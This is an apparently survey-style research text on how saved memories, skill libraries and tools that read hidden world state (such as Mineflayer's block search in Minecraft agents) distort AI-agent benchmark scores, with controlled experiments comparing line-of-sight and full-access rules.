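EHRAgent's score varied threefold with the same model and tasks, depending on what the harness saved. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. For EHRAgent, they measured the resemblance with a code-plagiarism detector. They saw the same pattern in AgentDriver with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

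Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Two further experiments with AgentDriver give stronger evidence. In one, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one, and success rose at once. In the other, they added random errors to the initial examples, and success dropped quickly within 500 tasks even though the memory never changed. The agent was evidently using the content of the examples, including their mistakes.

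Mistakes can also multiply. If the harness retrieves a wrong solution and the agent imitates it, a rule that saves everything will store the imitation too, so the agent will have two bad examples for the next similar task. In the experiment with corrected paths, these errors did more harm over time under both the coarse rule and the rule that saved everything. Under the strict rule, the agent caught up with the corrected version and eventually passed it.

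The strict rule leaks information from the test. It uses the correct answers to the test tasks to decide what to save, so by the thousandth question the agent can draw on its solutions to earlier test questions, already checked against the answer key. Xiong and colleagues intend the rule as a stand-in for a human reviewer, which an agent in real use might well have, but its results don't show that an agent can improve unaided. The coarse rule is a better test of whether it can, and it nearly doubled EHRAgent's success rate but slightly lowered AgentDriver's.

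Deleting records can also raise a score. EHRAgent scored 42.88% with 248 records when those that had led to poor results or had fallen out of use were also deleted, compared with 38.89% with all 1,012. Here, too, the correct answers determined which records counted as poor.

Coding agents show a similar habit. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examines 76 programming tasks that an agent without a memory solved three times out of three. With one of five memory systems, the agent had 115 failures in which a retrieved memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agent tended to treat the old solution as the answer without checking whether it suited the new task. It sometimes applied the solution to the wrong component or kept using it despite contrary evidence. In the formula above, s₁ was lower than s₀ on these tasks. Memory could not have raised the score, because the agent already solved every task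 without it, so the result doesn't show that memory does more harm than good overall.

A saved false belief can distort a score as much as a saved solution. In one *SEAR* experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 practised robot tasks without an external judge and had to write its own test for whether an object was in place. It based the test on 16 attempts, including three failures in which, by chance, nothing moved. The test later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent stopped whenever the test reported success, so it ended most of these attempts too early. It also recorded as a fact that the test was reliable, and every later session inherited that belief. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

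Good entries can also get worse over time. Some harnesses periodically ask a model to condense the memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that after 200 rounds of this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, two smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, scored within one success of their results without any memory. The memory was limited to 50 entries throughout, so the loss came from the quality of the entries, and an earlier test would have given higher scores.

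### Which agents gain from a library

The *SEAR* study is the most thorough test of skill libraries discussed here. Wang, Li and colleagues gave five language models 330 simulated robot tasks in five groups. For each task, the model had one or two hours to write and improve a control program. A separate judge then ran the finished program from starting positions the model had not seen. In one condition, the model began every task with an empty library, and in the other it inherited the programs and notes from all its earlier tasks. The researchers ran most conditions three times.

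The library helped most when a model was neither very good nor very bad at the tasks already. Each of the five models worked on each of the five groups, which gives 25 pairs, and the average gain across them was:

- 0.9 points where the model scored above 80% without a library;
- 12.0 points where it scored between 30% and 80%;
- 3.0 points where it scored below 30%.

The formula for the gain, h(s₁ − s₀), explains this pattern. If a model already succeeds nearly every time, s₁ can't be much higher than s₀. A weak model has plenty of room to improve, but it writes little worth saving and seldom reuses it, so h is small. Wang, Li and colleagues withdrew one weak model, Inkling-small, whose three libraries contained 0, 2 and 6 skills after 47 tasks.

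Part of any apparent gain from a library of stored skills is luck. One study measured how much by rerunning tasks on which a model had scored zero in two runs without a library. The model had some success on 32.5% of these tasks in a further run with a library, and on 22.5% in a third run without one. About two thirds of the apparent gain would therefore have appeared in an ordinary rerun, and the remaining 10 percentage points can be attributed to the library.

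Most of the skills the agents saved went unused. On RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, Opus's libraries each contained more than 300 skills, but a finished program typically imported five. Across the study, the most-used tenth of the skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. The skills that carried over from one simulator to another were general routines for gripping and moving, not solutions to particular tasks. One routine for picking up a bowl by its rim appeared in 66 later programs. This suggests that much of the gain came from combining saved routines rather than replaying stored solutions.

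When a model uses a library written by another model, its score can partly reflect the other model's ability. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library and 42.4% with its own, which consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether a grasp had worked. Wang, Li and colleagues then gave it libraries written by other models. For each task, they used only what the other model had saved before attempting it, so the library could not include a solution from that attempt. GPT-5.6-sol scored 55.7% with Kimi-k3's library and 60.6% with Opus's. Opus scored 61.9% without a library, so a reader who saw only the 60.6% and 61.9% scores would conclude that GPT-5.6-sol and Opus were about equally good at these tasks.

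## How facts the agent never saw reach its decisions

Emptying an agent's memory removes its stored solutions but not its privileged information, because functions such as mineBlock stay in the harness.

### One call to mineBlock

Suppose Voyager's character is standing in a tunnel with an iron pickaxe, and there is diamond ore 12 blocks away behind solid stone. GPT-4 writes a program that calls mineBlock("diamond_ore"). The call works as follows:

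1. The Minecraft server has already sent the bot the contents of the nearby chunks. A chunk is a column of the world, 16 blocks by 16, that runs from the bottom of the map to the top. The data include buried blocks as well as exposed ones.
2. mineBlock calls Mineflayer's search function, findBlocks, which checks the loaded chunks for diamond ore within 32 blocks of the bot.
3. The search returns the ore's position without testing whether anything blocks the bot's view of it.
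4. A collection routine plans a path to that position, digs through any stone in the way, and mines the ore.

A sphere with a radius of 32 blocks holds about 137,000 blocks, and one call searches all of them. A human player in the same tunnel would see only stone and have to guess which way to dig.

Diamonds usually lie more than 32 blocks below the surface, so an agent that calls mineBlock in a meadow gets a message that there are none nearby and still has to know to dig down. But the message is itself privileged information. An agent that receives it deep underground can conclude that there is no diamond within 32 blocks in any direction, which a human player could establish only by digging out a lot of rock.

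Mineflayer would also support a stricter tool. Tessl's *world interaction*, a copy of part of the library's documentation, lists a function called canSeeBlock that checks whether the bot can see a given block, but the standard search doesn't use it.

Yi and colleagues conclude that a tool like mineBlock is part of the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For an agent that relies on its senses, the policy is a function of hₜ, the history of its observations up to time t. Adding mineBlock to the harness makes the policy a function of (hₜ, xₜ), where xₜ is the complete state of the simulated world. A benchmark that counts diamonds therefore scores the model's decision to get a diamond together with the tool's selection of which diamond to get and which way to go.

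Every tool takes some work off the model. Mineflayer, for example, saves it from having to move a mouse, and few people would call that cheating. Whether a tool is fair depends on how much information it needs. A tool can walk to a block that the agent has already seen, or dig a tunnel until ore appears in the wall, without reading anything hidden. Yi and colleagues built tools of this kind, which keep the simple commands but leave the searching to the agent.

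### Three places where facts get in

Yi and colleagues distinguish three read sites, the points where world facts enter an agent. At the push site, the harness adds facts to the model's input that the model didn't request. A prompt that lists nearby blocks leaks information if the list includes ore behind a wall. At the query site, the model requests facts. In Voyager and MineLand, for example, the model can write a program that calls findBlocks directly and prints the result. At the tool site, code reads the world while it carries out an action, as mineBlock does when it picks a target. The tool site also includes anything the tool then reports to the model.

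Leaks through an agent's tools are the easiest to overlook because the leaked facts may never reach the model. A researcher could read every prompt and answer from a run and find no mention of the ore's position, even though the bot walked straight to the ore.

Yi and colleagues read the released code of existing agents, without running it, to find out which sites the agents leave open. In the table, "limited" means that the code restricts the site to what the character could perceive, and "open" means that nothing restricts it or only a prompt instruction does. Odyssey is a Minecraft agent that divides its work among a planner, an actor and a critic.

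| Agent | Push | Query | Tool | How it finds targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | open | open | open | search of loaded chunks, up to 32 blocks away |
| Odyssey | open | no such site | open | search of loaded chunks, up to 32 blocks away |
| ADAM | limited | no such site | open | search of loaded chunks, up to 32 blocks away |
| MineLand | limited | open | open | search of loaded chunks, up to 48 blocks away |
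| MP5 | limited | limited | open | grid of blocks, up to 5 away in each direction |
| VPT, JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 | limited | no such site | no such site | learned controller that sees the screen |

In all five agents with handwritten tools, facts the agent never saw can reach its decisions through those tools. This includes the three agents whose designers tried to limit what the model knows. MineLand's queries can also bring in unseen facts, because the model can ignore the instruction to ask only about visible blocks.

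The open sites differ in how much information they reveal, which the table doesn't show. In the released code, MP5's grid holds 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 blocks, about 1% of what Voyager's search covers, so MP5 has to get close to a target by other means before its controller can detect it through rock. Qin and colleagues describe a grid only three blocks wide, so the released code may not match the agent they tested.

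The agents in the last row have no tool site because their controllers work from the screen. VPT, for example, learned keyboard and mouse control from online videos. The game draws only what is in view, and such a controller has no function that takes the words "diamond ore" and returns a position, so it has to dig until ore appears on the screen. MP5-core uses this type of controller, so it has no open tool site.

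### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues also define an agent with no leaks, starting from an explicit rule about what the agent may know. Under their main rule, the agent knows about any block or creature that a straight line from its eye reaches within 64 blocks, and about any block it has touched, placed or broken. It forgets anything it hasn't observed for 20 seconds. It always knows its own position, health and inventory, and it can request a picture of the view ahead. These facts and pictures make up the agent's evidence.

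An agent is evidence-closed if each of its decisions depends on the world only through this evidence. These decisions include what the harness puts in the prompt, how it answers a query, which target and route a tool chooses, and what the tool reports afterwards. Physical events are exempt, so the bot can still bump into a wall it didn't know about, and the collision then becomes evidence.

The definition has an equivalent form that compares two worlds. Let e be the evidence an agent has gathered so far, and let D(e, x) be the probability distribution of its next decision in world x. The agent is evidence-closed if

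D(e, x) = D(e, x′)

for every pair of worlds x and x′ that could have given it the same evidence e. The condition concerns probabilities because language models choose partly at random. An agent may turn left in one run and right in the next, as long as the odds are the same in both worlds. In computer security, a similar condition called non-interference says that secret data must not affect what an outsider can observe.

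Yi and colleagues tested their own software on pairs of worlds. In one pair, a bot with an iron pickaxe stands in a closed cobblestone room. Diamond ore lies outside the room, at a different spot in each world, and the bot has seen neither spot. A fixed script queries for diamond ore and then orders the bot to collect it. Under the line-of-sight rule, the query returned nothing and the bot mined nothing in either world. When the tools could read everything in the loaded chunks, as Mineflayer's can, the bot mined the ore in both. In a control run under the line-of-sight rule, the same order worked after the bot had visited the ore, so a broken tool did not explain the earlier failures.

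An evidence-closed agent must also make mistakes when its information is out of date. In another pair of worlds, the bot sees a sheep, which is then hidden by a wall. The sheep stays put in one world, and the script moves it six blocks away in the other. Under the line-of-sight rule, the bot headed for the old position in both worlds and failed to shear the sheep that had moved. With access to the loaded chunks, it went to the right place each time, although it had seen nothing to show that the sheep had moved.

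Whether an agent counts as closed depends on which information the rule admits. If the rule admits everything in the loaded chunks, an agent that reads the location of buried ore still counts as closed. A benchmark therefore needs a stated rule before readers can tell what closure means for the score.

Closure also doesn't rule out most stored solutions. It requires the agent to start with no facts specific to the test world, so storing a diamond's coordinates from an earlier run on the same seed would violate it. But a saved crafting plan contains no such facts, so an evidence-closed agent can still have the kind of memory that Wang, He and Lu objected to.

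### Earlier limits on what an agent may know

Before this definition existed, designers of Minecraft benchmarks had already limited what agents could know. Fan and colleagues gave MineDojo a simulated LIDAR, a sensor that casts rays from the agent and returns the true type of each block they hit. They called this privileged information and left it out of the benchmark's specification. They allowed the agent its position, compass direction and the contents of the 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around it, to match what human players know. The cube can include a block that the player can't see, such as one behind the corner of a wall, but only right next to the agent.

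Whether a fact counts as privileged depends partly on which ability the test is meant to measure. In 2022, Fan and colleagues excluded LIDAR, which works much like the line-of-sight rule that Yi and colleagues adopted in 2026. Both give the exact type of whatever a ray hits, and neither reveals what is behind rock. Fan and colleagues wanted agents to recognise blocks from the screen image, so exact labels would have given the agents part of the answer. Yi and colleagues wanted to study search by itself, so they supplied perfect recognition and withheld only what was out of sight.

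*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use Mineflayer on requests that experienced players made while playing alongside an agent, such as fetching a pickaxe or collecting 20 oak logs. It criticises earlier tests for giving agents access to hidden state. Under its own policy, a run doesn't count if the agent uses administrator commands to create items or teleport the player, inspects the world's seed or the whole map, or scans beyond the loaded chunks.

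These rules block some large shortcuts, since an agent that could read the seed might work out where everything in the world is. But Mohan Doss and colleagues treat the loaded chunks as a "practical proxy for line of sight", which is a poor proxy underground. With the settings that Yi and colleagues used, the loaded area is nine chunks by nine and 384 blocks high, or almost eight million block positions, and most of the solid blocks are out of sight at any moment. This probably matters little for collecting oak logs, because trees stand in the open and a player could find them by looking around. For mining requests, however, the policy lets the agent search through rock, as mineBlock does.

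### Privileged information in training and scoring

Privileged information affects a score directly only if it reaches the agent's decisions during the test. Scoring, for example, has to use the true state of the world to check whether the agent really has a diamond. This does no harm as long as the result doesn't return to the agent during the run. It did return under the strict memory rule of Xiong and colleagues, where the answer key determined what the agent remembered. Yi and colleagues prevent this by sending the scoring data through a separate channel that the agent can't access.

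Privileged information can also influence an agent through its training rewards. Fan and colleagues kept the LIDAR out of the agent's observations but used it to compute rewards during training. These rewards can guide an agent towards a target while it learns, but the trained agent has to act without them. Its test score therefore fairly measures what it can do from the screen, but not how well it could have learned without the extra guidance.

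The same sensor can supply privileged information both during training and at test time. *RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a MineDojo agent in which GPT-4 writes code for some actions and a neural network learns the others by trial and error. For mining tasks, the training reward depends on how much closer the agent has come to its target, as measured by LIDAR. This use ends when training does. But the prompt that tells GPT-4 which observations its code can use also lists the names and distances of the blocks that the LIDAR rays hit. A program that steered by those readings would also use them at test time, which is outside MineDojo's benchmark specification.

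Agents plainly use Mineflayer's block search during testing. In imitation learning, a "privileged policy" is one that can read the simulator's true state. Researchers typically use it to teach a second policy that can't, and then test only the second. Yi and colleagues point out that with tool-based Minecraft agents, researchers test the privileged policy itself.

### The GPS and compass in indoor navigation

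Researchers who train simulated robots to find their way around buildings had met this problem earlier. In PointGoal navigation, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point such as "5 metres north, 10 metres east" of its start. It has a camera but no map. The original version of the task also gave it a perfect "GPS and compass" sensor, which continuously provided its position and heading relative to the start. Real robots can't count on such precise readings indoors.

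Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained robots on this task for 2.5 billion steps, the equivalent of 80 years of experience. They measured success weighted by path length (SPL). For one attempt,

SPL = S × l / max(l, p),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the robot's route. A robot scores 1 only if it always arrives by the shortest route. Their best robot, which used a depth camera, averaged 0.969 on validation buildings that it had not trained in and reached the goal 99.7% of the time. With an ordinary colour camera the average was 0.929.

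Wijmans and colleagues then trained a colour-camera robot without the GPS and compass. It scored 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. They also tested a robot with the GPS and compass but no camera. It handled short trips, which mostly involve turning towards the goal and walking straight, but scored only about 0.3 on routes of 20 to 25 metres, where the robot with a depth camera scored 0.95. The GPS and compass were therefore enough for much of the task on short trips, but on long ones the robot needed a camera as well.

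*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports a drop that looks even larger, with robots falling from 99.6% success to 0.3% under realistic conditions. But those conditions not only removed the sensor but also made the camera noisy and the robot's movements imprecise.

In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of noise from that of the missing GPS and compass. They kept the camera and movement noise but restored the perfect GPS and compass, and the success rate was 99.8%. The missing sensor was therefore the main cause of the drop, and perhaps the only one.

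Partsey and colleagues also showed that robots could recover most of the performance they had lost. They trained a second network to estimate the robot's movement by comparing successive camera images. The navigation network had learned with the robot's true position from the simulator, and for the test they replaced that position with the estimate, without further training. This raised the best published success rate on the realistic version of the task from 71% to 94%. The true position is a clear example of privileged information that helped in training and was absent from the test.

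So the 0.3% shows how heavily those particular robots depended on the sensor, but it is a poor measure of how hard the task is without it. Similarly, if a Minecraft agent fails once it can no longer search through rock, its earlier score depended on that access, but a different agent might learn to search well without it. The Minecraft leak is also harder to notice because the block search is inside a tool. Everyone who worked on PointGoal navigation knew about the sensor because it was listed among the robot's inputs.

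### The Gemini 4 Argon run

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an experiment that used an interface of this kind. Four copies of Google DeepMind's general-purpose coding agent played in a randomly generated world with one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

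The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer and reading the text output. They had the standard library and its route-planning plugin, but no skill library, handwritten tools or advice about the game. Two hobby projects had reported dragon kills shortly before, but with more help. One gave its agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world and the Peaceful difficulty setting.

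The team started without saved programs or plans, so stored solutions from earlier runs can't explain the result. The agents saved code, including 42 helper functions, but they wrote it themselves during the run. They also had web search, though none of their programs made a network request and they never mentioned a web source in their chat. The model had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, which Faldor and colleagues list among the limitations.

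The researchers are equally open about privileged information. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact positions of blocks and creatures around them, including blocks behind solid rock, and a plugin planned their routes. A typical program might send an agent to some coordinates and have it mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The team of agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld, within two hours. That is a quick start, but it is weak evidence of how well the agents can prospect for ore. The run also did not test whether they could recognise things on a screen or control the character with a mouse and keyboard.

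Other parts of the run depended much less on hidden facts. One agent had to find the stronghold, an underground structure with the portal to the dragon. It threw two magical eyes, which fly towards the stronghold, from different places, recorded their flight and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. Mineflayer supplied more precise positions than a player could judge by eye, but the agent still had to devise the method and write the code.

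The dragon fight took almost 14 hours, about half of the run. The agents could read the dragon's internal state, which human players can't see, including a number for its current behaviour phase. They still lost to it repeatedly. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. The agent then worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt, and the team destroyed all ten before killing the dragon. The crystals are in plain view, so privileged information can't account for that discovery, though the model may have known about them from its training.

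The run is therefore good evidence that these agents can write and debug code, coordinate, and keep working towards one goal for more than a day, but weak evidence about how well they explore. Faldor and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not vary the interface, so nobody knows how much longer the agents would have needed if they could mine only ore they had seen.

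## How much privileged information is worth in Minecraft

Measuring the value of hidden facts requires running the same agent in the same worlds with and without those facts. Yi and colleagues did this with six language models. For five of them, information about hidden blocks and creatures added 32 to 44 points to a score with a maximum of 300. Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs without this information and in 76% to 94% with it.

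*ADAM* (2024) had earlier reported, similarly, that Voyager performed significantly worse without the game's metadata. But Voyager receives the world only as text, so that test probably removed facts the agent could have seen along with facts it couldn't. Yi and colleagues withheld only the information outside the agent's view.

### Two access rules

Under the perception-grounded rule (G), which is the line-of-sight rule from the previous section, the agent knows only what it has recently seen or touched. A simulated sensor determines what the agent sees by casting rays from the character's eye in all directions.

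G gives the agent more information than human sight would. The agent sees behind itself and in the dark, and it never mistakes one kind of block for another. The sensor could still make the search unfairly hard if its rays missed blocks in plain view, so Yi and colleagues compared it with a denser sensor. After 20 seconds of walking, G's sensor had recorded 99.7% of the nearby blocks that the denser one detected in caves and 97.9% on the surface. It also recorded all 104 ore blocks that the denser sensor first detected within 32 blocks.

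Under the loaded-state rule, L, the agent knows everything in the loaded chunks, hidden or not, as a Mineflayer bot does. The loaded area extends four chunks in each direction, and the agent loses a chunk's data when that chunk is out of range.

L is what players would call X-ray vision. Some players cheat with modified versions of the game that show ore through stone, which works because the server sends the location of buried ore to every player's game. PaperMC's *Anti-Xray* documents a defence for server operators. In its simplest mode, the server sends fake stone in place of chosen ores, so a modified game can't show them.

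### Enforcing the rules

Yi and colleagues also enforce their rules on the server. The agent is a separate program that can query its recorded knowledge, call a tool, wait, or request a picture of the view ahead. The tools run on the server and choose targets and routes from the same recorded knowledge. If a route leads through unknown blocks, the character stops before the first one and plans again using what it can now see. A model therefore gains nothing by ignoring its instructions, and the researchers can switch between G and L by changing one setting.

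The paired worlds with the hidden ore and the moved sheep from the previous section belong to a set of 12 scripted scenes. In another pair, the character sees an open space on its route. The script then hides the space behind a wall and, in one world, fills it with stone. Under G, the route planner's starting map showed open space in both worlds, while under L it already contained the stone. All 12 scenes came out as predicted, but they are simple and few. Most of the assurance comes from the design, which gives the agent no other connection to the world.

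### Tasks and design

In the first task, Survival, the agent has one hour of game time to get as far as it can towards activating an End portal, the gateway to the Ender Dragon. There are 22 milestones, each with a fixed value v. A log is worth 10 points, an iron pickaxe 130, a diamond 150, obsidian 180, entry to the Nether 210, and an active End portal 300. The score is the value of the highest milestone reached:

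S = max { vⱼ : the agent reached milestone j in time }.

In the first task, one missing resource can block everything after it. In the second task, Discovery, the agent has two hours to collect as many different types of items as possible in any order, so a missing resource rules out only the items that need it.

The six models were Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest; three mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash; and two smaller ones, Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B. All six used the same harness, in which the model writes short programs from 46 ready-made functions and can load seven handwritten guides on topics such as ore mining and combat. These guides are close to worked solutions for parts of the task, so the scores aren't strictly zero-shot. But the agents had the guides under both rules, so the guides alone can't explain a difference between G and L.

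Each model played each task five times in each of ten worlds under each rule, which makes 100 runs per model and task. Yi and colleagues averaged the five runs for each world w and rule, then took the mean difference across worlds:

Δ = (1/10) Σ_w (Ȳ_{w,L} − Ȳ_{w,G}).

Comparing the rules within each world removes much of the variation caused by terrain, because diamonds near the starting point help the agent under either rule. If the rules made no difference, the probability that the differences in all ten worlds would have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

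### The main results

The table gives average scores, with 95% intervals for the differences in brackets.

| Model | Survival, G | Survival, L | Difference | Discovery, G | Discovery, L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 43.6 (36.4 to 50.8) | 136.8 | 171.9 | 35.1 (29.9 to 40.5) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 37.2 (30.8 to 44.2) | 118.7 | 132.6 | 13.9 (5.7 to 23.3) |
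| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 40.0 (33.0 to 46.6) | 93.8 | 113.6 | 19.8 (14.4 to 25.8) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 32.2 (25.4 to 40.0) | 69.0 | 83.5 | 14.5 (8.4 to 20.8) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 35.8 (24.6 to 49.6) | 54.5 | 74.5 | 20.0 (16.1 to 24.2) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 10.0 (−0.4 to 23.2) | 19.4 | 18.8 | −0.6 (−4.5 to 4.2) |

For the first five models, L raised the average Survival score in all ten worlds. A diamond pickaxe scores forty points more than an iron pickaxe. The gain in points depends on the values the researchers assigned to the milestones, but the share of runs that reach a milestone does not. DeepSeek reached a diamond in 32% of runs under G and 90% under L.

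Qwen 3.5 9B, the weakest model, gained little, and the interval for its gain includes zero. It reached an iron pickaxe or beyond in two of its 50 runs under L and in none under G, and it cannot make use of a diamond's location without that pickaxe.

### Comparing agents tested under different rules

Suppose one laboratory tests Kimi under G and another tests Qwen 3.8 Flash with standard tools, which amounts to L. A reader who sees 154.4 and 177.8 will conclude that Qwen is the better agent by 23.4 points. Under the same rule, Kimi leads by 16.6 points (G) or 20.2 points (L). The apparent lead consists of a real deficit and a larger bonus for access:

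Q_L − K_G = (Q_G − K_G) + (Q_L − Q_G) = −16.6 + 40.0 = 23.4.

DeepSeek and GLM under L also beat Kimi under G, by 22.4 and 14.2 points. Even Qwen 3.8 27B finishes slightly ahead, at 157.8.

Published comparisons have also mixed agents with different access to the game. In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that their agent obtained a diamond in 67.5% of games, compared with 20% for VPT. They shortened the time limit to ten minutes "for fair comparison". But VPT had to recognise blocks on the screen and work the controls itself, while their agent received block types from simulated LIDAR and used handwritten scripts to move the character.

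Zhu and colleagues took care to keep their agent from seeing ore through rock. It located targets only with rays and used a grid of surrounding blocks only to plan routes, so seeing through rock doesn't explain its 47.5-point lead over VPT. Saved plans explain much of that lead. Without its memory of successful action sequences, the agent scored 35%, a drop of 32.5 points.

*VistaWise* handles the problem by comparing its screen-based agent only with others that don't read the world through a programming interface. It includes seven such agents and leaves out those built on tools such as Mineflayer.

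### Where the agents get stuck

Under G, the three Flash models reach the iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of their runs. Iron ore is underground, but it is common and often exposed in caves. The models reach a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, and obsidian, which forms where lava meets water, in at most 4%.

They don't simply run out of time. The median run still had at least about 44 minutes of its hour left when it reached the iron pickaxe. When Yi and colleagues let DeepSeek continue under G for a second hour, the share of runs with a diamond rose from 32% to 46%, but the average score rose by only 7.4 points. It remained 29.8 points below the model's one-hour score under L.

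A stronger model gets further before it stalls. Kimi reached a diamond in 72% of its runs under G, but only 12% went on to obsidian and none entered the Nether. Under L, 82% reached obsidian and 52% entered the Nether.

In a full run, a delay at one milestone leaves less time for the later ones. To remove this effect, Yi and colleagues split Survival into 11 stages and tested each separately, supplying the necessary equipment. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts for the five stages that require the agent to find something hidden.

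| Stage | DeepSeek, G | DeepSeek, L | GLM, G | GLM, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 15 | 30 | 17 | 27 |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 11 | 30 | 9 | 28 |
| Collect ten obsidian | 8 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Find a Nether fortress | 7 | 23 | 1 | 19 |
| Activate an End portal | 0 | 23 | 0 | 10 |
| All five | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 | 29 of 150 | 105 of 150 |

In five other stages, such as collecting logs or building a portal from supplied obsidian, DeepSeek had nothing hidden to find, and it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under G and 149 under L. This rules out the explanation that G makes the tools clumsier in general. The remaining stage is a fight with blazes, the fire-throwing creatures of the Nether. DeepSeek won 2 of 30 attempts under G and 7 under L, and died in all the others, so knowing where the enemies were did little to keep it alive.

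DeepSeek also travelled farther under G when it looked for diamonds, covering a median of 163 blocks per attempt, compared with 66 under L. In the fortress stage, 19 of its 30 attempts under G ended in death, compared with 7 under L, probably because a longer search exposed it to more danger. All of these stages used a single world, so the exact rates might differ on other terrain.

If hidden facts explain the gap, L should increase discovery most for items that depend on those facts. With Qwen 3.5 9B excluded, L increased the number of item types discovered that depend on ores and other deep materials by 27% to 93%. The increase was 52% to 69% for items that depend on creatures or loot, which terrain can also hide, and 7% to 15% for natural blocks found on the surface. For items made from surface materials, the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 20% gain.

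### People under the same rule

To test whether a diamond is too hard to find from the information that G allows, Yi and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers who knew the basic rules of Minecraft. Each volunteer attempted the diamond stage once, with the same starting point, supplies and time limit as DeepSeek, and acted through the same functions. The volunteers succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek, and ran out of time in the other eight.

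G therefore leaves enough information to finish the stage. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The reason people did better is less clear. They saw the recorded blocks as a three-dimensional picture, while the model received them as structured data. The picture may have made unexplored areas easier to notice, or people may have chosen better places to dig.

One of the models' guides gave the standard advice, listing the depths at which ores occur and recommending branch mining, in which a player digs parallel tunnels to expose as much rock as possible. The agents followed this advice to some extent, since in Discovery they dug without a known target at least twice as often under G as under L.

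DeepSeek was worse than people at finding diamonds when both had equal access to information. Under L, it succeeded in all 30 attempts, and comparing that result with the 22 human successes would wrongly suggest that it was better.

### Which part of the access matters

L differs from G in three ways. It ignores obstacles, it covers a different area, and it remembers for longer. Yi and colleagues changed these one at a time and calculated the share of the gap that each change closes:

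R = (score after the change − score under G) / (score under L − score under G).

Letting the rays pass through solid blocks, while keeping G's range and memory, raised DeepSeek's score from 139.6 to 174.2. This closed 93% of the gap (R = 34.6 / 37.2). For GLM, the same change closed 96%. Almost all of the advantage therefore comes from seeing through obstacles.

Range and memory matter much less. Cutting L from four chunks in each direction to two did not shrink the gap, and neither did limiting L to 32 blocks, the distance Voyager's tools search. This is further evidence that loaded chunks, the limit Mohan Doss and colleagues set, are a poor stand-in for line of sight in mining tasks. Under G, an agent that never forgot a block gained only one point.

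Yi and colleagues then opened only the tool site. The model's prompts and its own queries followed G, but the tools could read everything under L. This recovered 70% of the gap for DeepSeek (interval 48% to 92%) and 98% for GLM (81% to 121%). GLM's figure averages uneven effects. It reached diamonds more often with open tools than under full L (88% of runs compared with 76%), but obsidian less often (26% compared with 38%).

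Part of the leak comes from a tool that digs a tunnel until it finds a requested block. Before digging, it checks whether the agent's records already contain one. With the tools open, DeepSeek called it 851 times, and in 737 of those calls the tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any block. When Yi and colleagues restricted only this lookup to G, the recovered share fell from 70% to 48%, so other tools must have been leaking too.

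Protecting only the prompt and the queries, as MP5 did, may therefore leave most of the advantage in place. MP5 could be an exception, because its tools read only five blocks in each direction, and nobody tested a range that short.

Prompts and queries could be worth more than the remaining 30% of the gap. An agent can learn where a diamond is from either a query or a tool, and it needs to learn this only once, so opening the queries alone might also recover most of the gap. To find out, researchers would have to open and close the sites in different combinations, a design that a later section covers.

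### Other agents and narrower sight

The gap isn't specific to one harness. Yi and colleagues repeated Survival with DeepSeek in a general-purpose agent loop that had no handwritten guides and called one tool at a time. L added 43.6 points when the loop used the main harness's functions and 55.2 when it had only the basic tools. Both gaps are larger than the 37.2 points in the main experiment, though they tested only one model this way.

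The gap would probably also be larger for an agent with ordinary sight. When Yi and colleagues narrowed G to a 110-degree cone in front of the character, DeepSeek lost another 12.8 points and reached a diamond in only 10% of runs. Compared with that narrower view, L adds 50 points. An agent that had to recognise ore on the screen would also make some mistakes that are impossible with G.

A better search method could shrink the gap. None of the agents could build a skill library over many runs, as Voyager does. An agent that saved a good tunnelling routine could reuse it in new worlds without any hidden information. Yi and colleagues could not test Voyager because its Mineflayer code receives the loaded chunks directly and would bypass G.

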